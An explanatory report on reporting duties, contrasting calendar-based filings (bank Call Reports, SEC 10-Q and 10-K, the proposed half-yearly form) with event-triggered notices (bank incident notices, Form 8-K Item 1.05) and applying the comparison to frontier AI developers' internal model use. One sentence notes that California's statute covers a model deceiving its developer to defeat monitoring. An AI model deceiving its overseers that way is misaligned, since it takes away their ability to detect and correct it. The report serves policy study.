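# Event-triggered and calendar-based reporting duties for regulated firms and AI developers

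## Two kinds of reporting duty and the parts they share

A reporting duty is a legal obligation on a firm to give information about itself to a regulator or to the public. Two of the many reporting duties of American banks show how differently the law can set the timing. Every quarter, each bank must file a Call Report, a standard statement of its balance sheet and income, regardless of what happened that quarter. For the quarter that ended on June 30, 2026, most banks had until July 30, according to the official notice reproduced by Compliance Alliance (2026), a banking trade site. A bank must also notify its main federal regulator of a computer failure within 36 hours of determining that the failure is serious enough to require notice. This second duty depends on an event rather than a date, so a bank may go years without sending a notice.

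The Call Report is a calendar-based report, due at fixed intervals whether or not anything has happened. The 36-hour notice is an event-triggered report, due within a set time after a defined event. Some event-triggered reports, called advance notices, are due before the firm takes a planned step. For example, a company might have to tell a government that it intends to train a very large AI model some weeks before it starts. The triggering event is the company's own plan, and the deadline is counted back from the planned step.

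Regulators of securities, banking, medicine and nuclear power have long used both timetables. A listed American company, for instance, publishes periodic accounts and files a notice on Form 8-K if one of a list of events occurs between them. More recently, legislators in California, New York and the European Union have written reporting duties for the companies that develop the most capable AI models. They also have to decide which facts must reach a regulator within hours or days and which can wait for a routine report.

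### The six parts of a duty

Any reporting duty must specify six things: who must report, what triggers the duty, when the report is due, what it must contain, who receives it and how it is followed up. FFIEC (2023), the council through which federal bank supervisors agree on common forms, sets the terms of the Call Report. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, the three main federal bank supervisors, set the terms of the 36-hour notice in a joint rule, *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021).

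| Part | Call Report | Notice of a computer failure |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Every national bank, state member bank, insured state nonmember bank and savings association | Banking organisations that the three agencies supervise |
| Trigger | The last calendar day of the quarter | An incident that has materially disrupted the bank, or is reasonably likely to |
| Clock | 30 calendar days from that day; 35 for some banks with foreign offices | As soon as possible, and at most 36 hours from the bank's own determination |
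| Content | Standard schedules of assets, liabilities, income and capital | No set content |
| Recipient | A central database that the supervisors share | The bank's main federal regulator, in confidence |
| Follow-up | An amended report if the supervisor finds significant errors | No second report under the rule |

Banking law covers every institution and varies the form by size. Banks with $100 billion or more in assets complete the longest version of the Call Report, and most domestic banks below $5 billion may file the shortest. Lawmakers who regulate AI want to cover only a handful of developers among many thousands of software firms, so they need a threshold, and they have usually based it on the amount of computation used to develop a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, calls such thresholds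 imperfect but necessary. It mentions the number of users as another possible measure and advises lawmakers to provide for replacing the metric itself as the technology changes.

The firm that must report may also lack the facts. When an outside company runs a bank's software, that company must alert the bank to a material outage, and the bank then decides whether to notify its regulator. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in AI, where the signs of a failure may be scattered among the developer, its cloud provider and the businesses that build products on the model, so that none of them has all the evidence.

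A calendar-based report is due on a fixed date, which leaves no room for dispute about when the duty applies. An event-triggered report depends on a legal definition, so small changes of wording matter a great deal. The bank supervisors first proposed to cover any incident that "could" materially disrupt a bank, then narrowed this to incidents "reasonably likely" to do so after commenters objected that "could" was too broad. In AI policy, definitions differ mainly in whether they require actual harm or only danger. Sidhu and colleagues found that most official definitions, including the one in the European Union's AI Act, require harm that has already occurred. These definitions leave out near misses, which are events that could have caused a reportable incident but did not. California's statute goes further in one respect, since it also covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat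 monitoring, where this materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been harmed.

A clock has a length and a starting point, and the starting point can matter more. The 36 hours begin only once the bank has determined that the incident qualifies, and the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC expected banks to take a reasonable time to make that determination. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation sets a longer limit of 72 hours for notice of a personal data breach, but that period starts when the company becomes aware of the breach. A bank that took two days to reach its determination could notify its regulator 84 hours after discovering the failure and still be within the outer limit. For a calendar-based report, the equivalent is the filing lag, the time between the end of the period and the due date, and banks get no extensions of it.

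How much a report can contain depends on how soon it is due. The supervisors defended the 36-hour limit partly by arguing that the notice requires no assessment or analysis. An email or telephone call is enough, and the bank need only say that a qualifying incident has occurred. Banks have a month to prepare the Call Report, and the law requires the chief financial officer to sign a declaration that it is correct and two or three directors to attest to the same.

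Experts have not agreed on the purpose of AI incident reports, which makes it hard to decide what the reports should contain. A short form is enough to show investigators where to look, but explaining causes requires technical detail that a developer may not have in the first days. The European Commission has chosen an iterative approach, in which the initial report gives a likely cause and the final report gives the root cause. Sidhu and colleagues compare this approach with frameworks from the OECD and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which call for detailed categories of cause from the outset.

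A report can go to a regulator in confidence, to the public, or to both in different versions. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing AI reports by subject. Details of current and upcoming training would go only to government because they are commercially sensitive. Evidence of dangerous capabilities, accidents and near misses would also go to independent experts, and to other developers on condition that they report too. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a company's defences against malicious employees in a confidential annex, because publishing them would help the people they are meant to stop.

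Follow-up includes corrections, later reports on the same event, and whatever the recipient does with the information. An early notice usually needs a later report because the sender knows so little when sending it. The recipient's role gets less attention than it should, since a fast deadline achieves little if the recipient can't understand the report. According to Kolt and colleagues, before a government body can use AI reports, it needs secure handling of sensitive material, technical competence, the legal authority and resources to act, and independence. They write that governments still had to develop this combination.

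### What each timetable is good for

A firm with a calendar-based reporting duty has no choice about whether to file. If a bank misses the deadline for its Call Report, the supervisor can tell without knowing anything about events inside the bank. Banks also report as of the close of business on the same day, on standard forms and by consistent methods, so a supervisor can compare one bank with another, or this quarter with the same quarter a year ago. Much of what a regulator wants to know about a firm is gradual change, which no single event would reveal.

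Event-triggered reports lack that comparability but arrive sooner. The Federal Reserve (2021) described the incidents banks must report as those that threaten a bank's viability, its service to customers or the stability of the financial sector. In such cases, a figure in next month's filing is of little use. Early notice lets supervisors judge the threat to the bank, approve requests for help from the Treasury, issue guidance to other banks and respond before the trouble spreads through the system.

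The weakness of event-triggered reporting is that the firm's staff must notice an event and classify it correctly before the regulator learns of it. If no report arrives, there may have been no event, or the firm may have missed it or decided that it fell just below the reporting threshold. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. A developer that relied on its monitors alone would presumably have learned of many of those late or not at all. The bank supervisors tried to make doubtful cases easier by stating that they would not generally act against a bank that notified them by mistake. This makes banks less hesitant to report, but it doesn't help when nobody has noticed the event.

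Advance notice largely avoids this problem because a firm knows its own plans. It also arrives while the plan can still change. But it cannot provide evidence about results. Before a developer has trained a model, nobody has measured what the model can do.

### The vocabulary of frontier AI

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that takes large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can support many different applications. Bommasani and colleagues use the term "frontier model" for the most capable foundation models, while Kolt and colleagues use it for highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Both definitions work in discussion but are awkward in a statute, because a company has to know whether the law applies to it before anyone has established how capable or dangerous its model is.

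A developer creates a model through a training run, a long computation on many specialised chips that repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical values, called weights, until it performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model outside the developer's control and remove its safety measures. The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The California and New York laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A computer performing a billion billion operations per second would need a little over three years to do that many.

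An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, usually in a controlled setting. Testers look for the failures they have thought of, and real use may reveal others. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little human direction between them, choosing its actions and using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Internal use is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without public release. Delaney and colleagues also count staff use of released models with wider access or fewer safety filters than customers get.

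### Why timing is in dispute for AI

Quarterly reports usually give a fair picture of a bank's balance sheet, even though it can change abruptly. It is less clear that they would do the same for a frontier developer. Anthropic began using an early version of its model Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, and announced it six weeks later, on April 7. The model could find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities on its own. Had Anthropic been reporting on the Call Report's timetable, its filing for the quarter to March 31 could have arrived as late as April 30, 65 days after internal use began and more than three weeks after the public announcement. Developers also modify their internal systems continually, and Delaney and colleagues warn that many small changes can add up to a system much riskier than the one the company last assessed.

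Much of the risk arises in this period before release. An internal model may have access to the company's code, its security controls and the systems that train its successors, while outsiders have little chance to test it. The length of the period varies. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch, and outside testers had GPT-5 for only three weeks. A reporting duty that began at release would not cover this period. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that developers increasingly rely on internal models for AI research, and that no standard procedure exists for reporting on them.

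Earlier and wider reporting has drawbacks too. Kolt and colleagues note that a developer obliged to disclose the results of its safety tests may test less rigorously. Each extra report also takes up officials' time and the company's. Deciding what to tie the deadline to is a harder problem. A date, such as a number of weeks before release, is easy to apply but may have little connection with the danger. A threshold of capability or risk is closer to what regulators care about but, as Kolt and colleagues concede, may be harder to define.

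Delaney and colleagues propose using both kinds of duty. A developer would keep on file a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its internal use of a model is acceptably safe. If a more capable system, weaker safeguards or an unforeseen incident undermined that argument, the developer would have 14 days to send the regulator a new safety case. A quarterly report would catch small changes that accumulate without triggering the 14-day duty. The developer would still decide when its own argument has failed, much as the bank decides when its 36 hours begin.

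## How calendar-based reports work, and what falls between them

When reports are due on fixed dates, a firm does not have to judge whether something reportable has happened. But readers must wait to learn about an event, first for the rest of the reporting period in which it occurs and then for the firm to file its report.

Each year, listed American companies file three quarterly reports on Form 10-Q and an annual report on Form 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. The annual report covers the fourth quarter, which has no separate quarterly report. Banks file a Call Report for all four quarters.

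### From the end of the period to publication

The cycle starts on the last day of the quarter. The income statement covers the whole period, while the balance sheet shows only what the company owned and owed at the end of that day.

The company's accountants then close the books. They stop adding transactions to the quarter, estimate amounts such as bills that have not yet arrived, and combine the records of subsidiaries. Other staff write management's discussion of the results and update the sections on market risk, lawsuits, defaults and material changes in the company's risks. (A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.) In *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), the SEC's proposal to make quarterly reports optional, one company describes a dedicated team of five full-time employees, an internal review team of eight and a disclosure committee of 13.

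An independent accountant reviews the 10-Q but audits the annual accounts. In a review, the accountant mainly questions staff and compares figures, then reports whether it knows of any material changes the statements need. An audit requires far more evidence because it ends in an opinion on whether the statements are fair, which a review does not give. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer then sign certificates that cover false statements, omissions and the company's internal controls.

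Larger companies must file the 10-Q within 40 days of the end of the quarter and smaller ones within 45. The 10-K is due within 60, 75 or 90 days of the end of the fiscal year, depending on the company's size. A company that can't meet the deadline may notify the SEC and take five more days for a 10-Q or 15 for a 10-K. Companies file both reports in EDGAR, the SEC's public database, with machine-readable tags on the figures.

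A bank closes its books in the same way for the Call Report but usually has only 30 days. No outside accountant has to review the report first. The supervisors' central database checks the figures automatically, and the bank must correct or explain any it flags. The chief financial officer and the directors sign the report, and the supervisors publish most of it online. Standard schedules and the lack of an outside review presumably help banks meet the shorter deadline.

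### How long an event waits

Let T be the length of the reporting period and L the filing lag, both in days. An event that happens t days into the period waits T − t days for the period to end and then L days for the report. If the event is equally likely to fall on any day, T − t averages half the period, so:

average wait = T/2 + L

The shortest wait is L, for an event on the last day, and the longest is T + L, for an event on the first day. The table applies the formula to a 365-day year and assumes the firm files on the due date.

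| Report | Period (days) | Filing lag | Shortest wait | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call Report | 91 | 30 | 30 | 76 | 121 |
| Form 10-Q, larger company | 91 | 40 | 40 | 86 | 131 |
| Half-yearly report due in 40 days | 182 | 40 | 40 | 131 | 222 |
| Fourth quarter, in a 10-K due in 60 days | 91 | 60 | 60 | 106 | 151 |

A large company that files quarterly has 40 days to file each of its three interim reports and 60 days to file its annual report, so the average wait between an event and the report covering it is about 91 days. With one half-yearly report and one annual report, the average would be about 141 days. For the smallest companies, which have 45 days for an interim report and 90 for the annual one, the same change would raise the average from about 102 days to 159.

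Cutting ten days from the filing lag shortens the average wait for a report by ten days, twice as much as cutting ten days from the reporting period. Still, the period is usually so much longer than the lag that it makes up most of the length of the longest waits. Even if a firm filed at midnight on the last day of each quarter, an event would go unreported for 46 days on average. To bring the average down to 36 hours, the limit for a bank's notice of a computer failure, a firm would have to file a report for each day within 24 hours of that day's end. Nearly all those reports would be nil returns, stating that nothing reportable happened.

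Under the Call Report's timetable, Anthropic could have waited 65 days to report its internal use of Mythos Preview, a little less than the average. If that use had begun on January 1, it could have waited 119 days. The delay in quarterly summaries of AI risk likewise depends on when in the quarter an event occurs.

Investors often learn a company's main results earlier than the formula suggests, because many companies publish them in an earnings release before filing the full report. The SEC counted releases for companies that filed an annual report during 2024 and had filed all three quarterly reports before it. Larger companies issued a release with about 92 percent of their quarterly and annual reports, but those in the SEC's "smaller reporting company" category did so with only 56 percent. Edward Xuejun Li and K. Ramesh (2009), in *Market Reaction Surrounding the Filing of Periodic SEC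 Reports*, found that share prices responded to a quarterly report only when no earnings announcement had come before it. Investors in many small companies therefore first learn the quarter's results from the 10-Q, while a large company's 10-Q often confirms and expands on results they already have.

### The proposal for half-yearly reports

On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed to let companies replace their three quarterly reports with a single half-yearly report on a new Form 10-S. The new form would require the same kinds of information as the 10-Q, for six months instead of three, and have the same 40- or 45-day deadline. The 10-K would cover the second half of the year. Companies would choose once a year by ticking a box on the cover of the 10-K and could not switch midyear. Those that left the box blank would keep filing quarterly. The SEC estimates that 5,976 companies now file on the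 quarterly schedule.

American companies have reported half-yearly before. The SEC introduced annual reports in 1935 and event-triggered reports on Form 8-K in 1936. From 1946 to 1953 it also required many companies to report their sales each quarter. It adopted a short half-yearly form in 1955 and replaced it with the quarterly 10-Q in 1970. The Wheat Report, an internal review of disclosure, had concluded in 1969 that a regular quarterly report would be more useful than the "irregular 8-K report" of the time.

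The SEC now argues that Form 8-K has improved enough to alter that judgement. In 1970 the form's deadline still depended partly on the calendar. A company had until ten days after the end of the month in which an event occurred, which by the formula above meant an average wait of about 25 days. Since 2004 the general limit has been four business days from the event, and the SEC has greatly lengthened the list of events that a company must report. Since 2000 Regulation FD has also required a company that gives important information to selected investors or analysts to give it to the public. The SEC concludes that companies disclose important news sooner through Form 8-K than they could through a 10-Q.

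This argument is persuasive for companies whose value depends on distinct events. The SEC's example is a biotechnology company with no revenue, whose shareholders care more about trial results and regulatory approvals than quarterly accounts. The argument is less persuasive where the important change is gradual. If a retailer's sales fall a little each month, the decline may never require it to file an 8-K. A company that publishes quarterly earnings must furnish them on Form 8-K, but its own decision to publish triggers that duty. The SEC concedes that a company that stops publishing quarterly results would have nothing to furnish under this part of the form, and that no outside accountant has to review an earnings release. A frontier AI developer has both kinds of news, since the start of a training run is a single event, while the small modifications that worry Delaney and colleagues accumulate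 over time.

The case for the change also rests on cost and choice. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, argued that rigid rules had kept companies and their investors from choosing the reporting frequency that suits them (Atkins, 2026). He wants to encourage more companies to go public and stay listed. The SEC estimates that the direct cost for an average company is $330,000 a year for three 10-Qs and $132,000 for one 10-S, a saving of $198,000. The burden varies widely. In a 2019 Nasdaq survey, companies reported a median of 300 hours of employee time per quarter, but an average of 853 and a maximum of 20,000. Of the 183 companies that answered a question about half-yearly reporting, three-quarters thought it would benefit them or their investors.

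Investors who use the reports tend to disagree. In a 2019 survey by the CFA Institute, a body for investment professionals, 91 percent of the 705 members who responded agreed that quarterly reports were important because of the financial detail and discussion they add. Persson (2026), in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, objects that a system with more options may make the market less standardised. If one airline reports in April and its competitor not until August, an analyst can't compare their first quarters until much later, if at all.

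The SEC sets out many of the other objections in its own economic analysis. Longer gaps between reports give a greater advantage to investors who can buy other information, such as satellite images that give clues to a retailer's business. Share prices may stay wrong for longer and then jump further when the figures arrive. Shareholders have fewer chances to catch a bad strategy early, and auditors who look at the books less often may find errors later. Some of these harms fall on people outside the company, including competitors and investors in other firms, so a company that weighs only the effects on itself may choose to report too rarely. The SEC also acknowledges that managers may prefer to delay bad news, even when their shareholders would want to hear it.

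Market pressure may limit how many companies use the option to report half-yearly. Lenders often require quarterly figures by contract. When a company sells new securities, the underwriters (the banks that handle the sale) usually ask its accountant to state in a letter that it has seen no sign of a problem with the recent figures. Current auditing standards allow the accountant to give this assurance only up to a date less than 135 days after the end of the last period it audited or reviewed. Half a year is about 182 days, so a company that reported half-yearly could not get the letter for part of the year without an extra review.

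Insider trading law also gives companies a reason to publish current figures. BCLP's *SEC Proposes Option for Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes remarks by the director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance before the proposal. He knew that accountants and some institutional investors opposed the idea, but he pointed out that current financial information would still have to be disclosed before a company bought back shares or its directors and officers traded. He therefore expected most companies to continue publishing quarterly figures. If he is right, the proposal would remove less information than its critics fear, but investors in those companies would still lose the accountant's review and the officers' certificates for two of the three interim quarters.

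The comment period closed on July 6, 2026, and the SEC reported receiving many comments. It had not adopted the rule by late November. The law firm A&O Shearman, in its November 23 analysis *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), expects final rules from the agency's wider programme in early 2027 and doubts that they will all survive a change of administration. A separate proposal from May 2026 could also give some companies longer to file. It would redraw the size categories so that about 81 percent of reporting companies fell outside the top group, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*. Companies now have 40 or 45 days to file an interim report, depending on their size category. If the SEC kept that link, most would have 45.

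### Does more frequent reporting change what firms do?

Critics of quarterly reporting say it makes managers short-sighted. A factory or a research programme costs money now and pays later, so a manager who has to show good results in three months has a reason to delay it. In a 2005 survey of 400 executives, 78 percent said they would give up at least a small amount of long-term value to make earnings look smoother. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people do, so researchers have looked at periods when the reporting rules changed.

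In *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018) studied the period from 1950 to 1970, when American companies were moving from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports. They compared companies whose reporting frequency increased with companies whose frequency did not, before and after each change. More frequent reporting was associated with an "economically large" decline in investment, and they thought short-sighted management was the most likely explanation. In *Financial Reporting Frequency and Corporate Innovation*, Fu and colleagues (2020) studied the same period and found that companies that reported more often also produced less innovation.

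Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal studied the United Kingdom, which required quarterly reports from 2007 to 2014. They found that introducing the requirement had no statistically significant effect on investment, but more analysts followed the companies afterward. By the end of 2015, fewer than 10 percent of companies had stopped issuing quarterly reports, and those that stopped without a voluntary substitute lost analyst coverage.

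Some evidence also supports the benefits that investors claim for frequent reporting. *Financial Reporting Frequency, Information Asymmetry, and the Cost of Equity* (Fu, Kraft and Zhang, 2012) examined how often American companies reported from 1951 to 1973. Companies that reported more often had a smaller gap between the prices at which dealers bought and sold their shares, a gap that tends to widen when dealers fear that some customers know more than they do. These companies also had a lower cost of equity, the return that investors demand for holding the shares. The results were similar for the companies that the rules had forced to change how often they reported.

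Both findings can be true of the same companies in the same years, because Kraft and his colleagues measured investment, while Fu, Kraft and Zhang measured the cost of capital. A company can raise money more cheaply because investors know more about it, while its managers turn down good projects because investors are watching the next quarter. A regulator needs to know which effect is larger, and neither study shows that.

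The difference between Kraft's result and the British one is harder to explain, since both concern investment, but the most likely reason is the content of the reports. British companies could satisfy the rule with an interim management statement, which described their position and the main events of the period in general terms. Nallareddy and colleagues found that many of these statements gave no sales or earnings figures. Managers would feel little pressure to meet a quarterly earnings target if their company didn't publish quarterly earnings. The British result is therefore weak evidence about the 10-Q, which contains full financial statements. It is still a useful warning for anyone designing a periodic report on AI, because a developer could file every quarter without giving the regulator anything to measure.

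The main weakness of the American evidence is its age. The SEC notes that trading technology, competition between markets and the role of large institutional investors have changed dramatically since 1973. Companies that chose to report more often may also have differed from the rest. *The Effect of Reporting Frequency on the Timeliness of Earnings* (2007), by Butler and colleagues, used 28,824 observations from 1950 to 1973 to test how quickly share prices reflected earnings information. Prices reflected it faster at companies that had chosen to move to quarterly reporting, but the paper found no significant improvement at companies that the SEC compelled to move in 1970. This seems to conflict with Fu, Kraft and Zhang's finding that compulsory changes helped as well, although the two teams used different measures of how well informed investors were.

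Results from other countries are just as mixed. In European data, Ernstberger and colleagues (2017) found that companies forced to move from half-yearly to quarterly reports manipulated their operations more, for example by overproducing or cutting optional spending. Kajüter and colleagues (2019) studied Singapore, where only companies above a certain size had to report quarterly, and compared firms just above and just below that threshold. They found no sign of short-sighted investment and no clear gains in information, and the duty reduced the value of the smaller firms it covered. After Austria dropped its quarterly requirement for the top segment of its stock market, Bornemann and colleagues found that few companies stopped reporting quarterly, but most left out the notes that explain the figures.

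The studies give no good reason to think that one reporting frequency suits every firm, and they suggest that the drawbacks of frequent reporting depend heavily on what the firm must report. A manager can improve this quarter's earnings by cutting research. It is less clear what a developer could cut to improve a quarterly account of its safety incidents, though it might put less effort into finding them.

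### Preparing for the reporting date

A firm that knows the reporting date can also change its position just before it and change it back just afterwards. This practice, called window dressing, works best on balance sheet figures, which describe a single day. The formula for waiting times doesn't apply here, since a change that the firm reverses before the date may never appear in any report.

The investment bank Lehman Brothers did this on a large scale before it collapsed in September 2008. Like other banks, it borrowed through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which a borrower sells securities for cash and promises to buy them back soon afterwards at a slightly higher price. Because a repo is in substance a loan, the securities normally stay on the borrower's balance sheet along with the debt. But when Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105 percent of the cash, a technique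 its staff called Repo 105, it recorded a sale and removed the securities from its balance sheet. It used the cash to pay off other debts shortly before the quarter ended, and a few days into the next quarter it borrowed again to buy the securities back.

Anton Valukas, the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, reported in 2010 that Repo 105 had removed $38.6 billion from the balance sheet at the end of the fourth quarter of 2007, $49.1 billion at the end of the first quarter of 2008 and $50.4 billion at the end of the second. For the second quarter of 2008, Lehman reported net assets of 12.1 times its equity, by its own measure of leverage. Without Repo 105, the figure would have been 13.9. Lehman's quarterly reports had gone through the usual steps, including an accountant's review and the officers' certificates. These steps are designed to check the figures for the reporting date, and give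 much less protection against a firm that arranges its affairs to suit that date.

Banks can do much the same legally and without unusual accounting, by borrowing less for a few days. Benjamin Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Market*, examined confidential daily records of the American tri-party repo market, in which a clearing bank handles the exchange between borrower and lender. He found that banks from outside the United States reduced their borrowing by about $170 billion on average at the end of each quarter, roughly a tenth of the whole market. Their borrowing recovered soon afterwards. Many of these banks calculated their leverage from quarter-end figures, while American banks had to use averages over the quarter and so had less to gain from a brief reduction. The comparison is persuasive because both groups borrowed in the same market on the same days.

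One remedy is to ask for the average over the period instead of the value on its last day. Suppose a bank borrows $100 billion on 89 days of a 90-day quarter and $50 billion on the last. A quarter-end report would show $50 billion, while the daily average would be $99.4 billion. To halve the average, the bank would have to borrow half as much throughout the quarter, which is what the regulator wants. The Call Report already has a schedule of quarterly averages, which banks calculate from daily or weekly figures.

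Averages require more record-keeping, and they can hide a short but dangerous peak. A bank that borrowed $300 billion for one day and $100 billion on the other 89 would report an average of about $102 billion. Where brief extremes matter, the firm should also report the maximum. For an AI developer, the maximum may often be more useful. Suppose staff ran a model with wide access to company systems for six weeks, then withdrew it on March 30. A list of the models in internal use on March 31 would omit it, but a report of the widest access that any model had during the quarter would include it.

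## How Form 8-K turns an event into a filing

Listed American companies use Form 8-K to report events that occur between their periodic reports. The form sorts these events into numbered items and requires a company to file only when an event matches a mandatory item, even if investors would want to know about other events. The company can report those voluntarily under Item 8.01.

### The list and its deadline

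Some items require a company to report events that need no interpretation, such as bankruptcy, a change of auditor or the loss of a director. Other items apply only if the company judges the event to be material. For example, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *SEC Form 8-K Current Reports*, a company must report the early end of a contract only if losing it is material.

| Item | Event | What the company must judge |
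|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | Bankruptcy or receivership | Nothing |
| 1.04 | A mine operator receives an imminent-danger order from safety inspectors | Nothing |
| 4.01 | The auditor resigns, or the company dismisses it or hires a new one | Nothing |
| 5.02 | A director or top executive leaves | Nothing |
| 1.01 | The company signs a contract outside its ordinary business | Whether the contract is material |
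| 1.02 | Such a contract ends early | Whether its ending is material |
| 2.06 | An asset loses value | Whether the accounts need a material charge |
| 1.05 | A cybersecurity incident | Whether the incident is material |

Even a simple event needs a legal definition of when it happens. Staff guidance from the SEC (2017), last updated in June 2024, covers several cases. If a customer gives 180 days' notice that it will end a material contract, the company must report when the notice arrives, even if it expects to persuade the customer to stay. If a contract renews every June 30 unless one side objects in January, the objection triggers the report. But if the contract expires on June 30 unless one side asks in January to renew it, and neither does, the company has nothing to report on Form 8-K, even though the contract ends on the same day.

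A company may come to depend on a contract that was minor when it was signed, but SEC staff say this change never triggers an 8-K. The company instead attaches the contract to the periodic report for the period in which the contract became material.

The present list dates mostly from 2004. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 409 required listed companies to disclose material changes in their finances or operations "on a rapid and current basis". It left the details to the SEC, which had already proposed a deadline of two business days in June 2002. Companies objected that they could not prepare an accurate filing so quickly, and the SEC settled on four.

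Until then, companies had five business days to report some events and 15 calendar days to report others, as FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Form 8-K* explains. The SEC also added eight events, among them signing or losing a material contract and finding that earlier accounts are unreliable. It moved two more, unregistered share sales and changes to shareholders' rights, from the quarterly and annual reports to Form 8-K. FindLaw's *SEC Accelerates and Expands Reporting of Significant Events on Form 8-K* counts 18 mandatory items and two optional ones after the rewrite, and notes that companies can't get the extra days allowed for a late 10-Q.

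Four business days is usually more than four calendar days. The form's instructions, which Holland & Knight (2023) reproduce in a briefing on the cyber rules, start the count the day after a weekday event. For a weekend event, the next business day counts as the first day. The table in WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024) puts the deadline for a Monday event on Friday and the deadline for a Tuesday event on the following Monday. Events on Friday, Saturday or Sunday must all be reported by Thursday. If events are equally likely on every day of the week and no holiday intervenes, the average wait is 5.3 days, compared with 86 days for a large company's 10-Q.

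A company may also disclose the event in a quarterly or annual report instead of filing a Form 8-K, if it files that report within the four days. SEC staff say that a change of auditor, or a finding that investors should no longer rely on past accounts, must always go on Form 8-K. Both can be signs of fraud, and a reader could easily miss them in a long report.

### Item 1.05, from discovery to amendment

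Before December 2023, the form had no item for hacking, so a company that suffered a serious attack had much freedom over when to tell investors. The SEC adopted one, Item 1.05, in July 2023 by three votes to two. Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, the two Republican-appointed commissioners, opposed it, according to DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025). Item 1.05 took effect for most companies on December 18, 2023, and for smaller ones six months later.

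When a company discovers an incident, it must decide whether the incident is material, but discovery does not start the four-day deadline. The SEC's rules define an incident as an unauthorised occurrence on or through the company's own information systems that endangers those systems or the information in them. The SEC first proposed that companies decide "as soon as reasonably practicable", but the final rule says "without unreasonable delay", according to a comparison of drafts by the law firm Debevoise (2023). The SEC gave examples of unreasonable delay, such as putting off a board committee's meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene, but it set no number of days for the decision.

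The company then applies the ordinary test of materiality, considering damage to its reputation as well as its costs. It must do this even if the attack has ended. The SEC's staff say that if a company pays a ransom, gets its data back and recovers the money from its insurer before assessing the incident, none of those facts is enough to show that the incident wasn't material.

If the company decides the incident is material, it has four business days to describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business. It may leave out technical details that would hinder the repair.

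Suppose a company finds an intruder in its network on Thursday, October 1, 2026, and its executives conclude on Monday, October 5, that the incident is material. The filing is due four business days after that conclusion, on Friday, October 9, which is eight days after discovery. If the four business days ran from discovery, the deadline would be October 7. But if the executives had not reached their conclusion until Monday, October 19, the company could have filed as late as October 23, provided that the delay was reasonable. The 36-hour limit for banks has the same weakness, because it also runs from the bank's own determination.

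If the company does not know the full effect by the deadline, it files what it has, states what is missing, and amends the filing within four business days of learning more. The SEC originally proposed putting these updates in the next 10-Q or 10-K but chose the faster timetable instead. Companies used this arrangement from the start. *New Form 8-K Item*, by the securities lawyer Dave Lynn (2023), describes what appeared to be the first filing. The company had detected the attack only the week before, its operations were still affected, and it did not yet know the full scope or impact.

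Only the Attorney General can grant a delay, by finding that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The SEC must receive that finding in writing before the deadline, and requesting a delay does not extend the deadline. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and a second can add up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final delay of up to 60 days, but only for risks to national security, for a maximum of 120 days in total. In the example above, an incident discovered on October 1 could go undisclosed until early February.

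A Form 8-K can be on time even if the company files it months after first learning of a possible incident, as AT&T did in 2024. AT&T learned on April 19 that a hacker claimed to have copied its customers' call records, and the theft turned out to cover nearly all of its wireless customers. The Justice Department approved a delay in May and another in June, and AT&T filed on July 12, 84 days after it first learned of the claim.

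The SEC reduced the consequences of misjudging materiality. As Lynn (2023) notes, a company that files late under Item 1.05 can still use Form S-3, a short form for selling new securities quickly. It also gets limited protection from the main antifraud rule for failing to file, but it is still liable for a false filing.

### How companies have used the item

Debevoise (2025) found that 26 companies had reported an incident under Item 1.05, the item for material incidents, by the end of 2024. Only seven identified a material impact in their first filing, two more did so in an amendment, and the other 17 never did. Some of the 17 may have had good reason to use the item, because an incident can matter to investors before its effects appear in the accounts. Others seem to have filed early to be safe.

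The SEC's staff regarded cautious filing as a problem. On May 21, 2024, Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, published *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* (Gerding, 2024). He acknowledged that the text of Item 1.05 does not forbid voluntary filings, but he encouraged companies to use another item, such as 8.01, for an incident that they had judged immaterial or had not yet assessed. If companies reported these incidents under Item 1.05 alongside material ones, investors could not tell which were serious.

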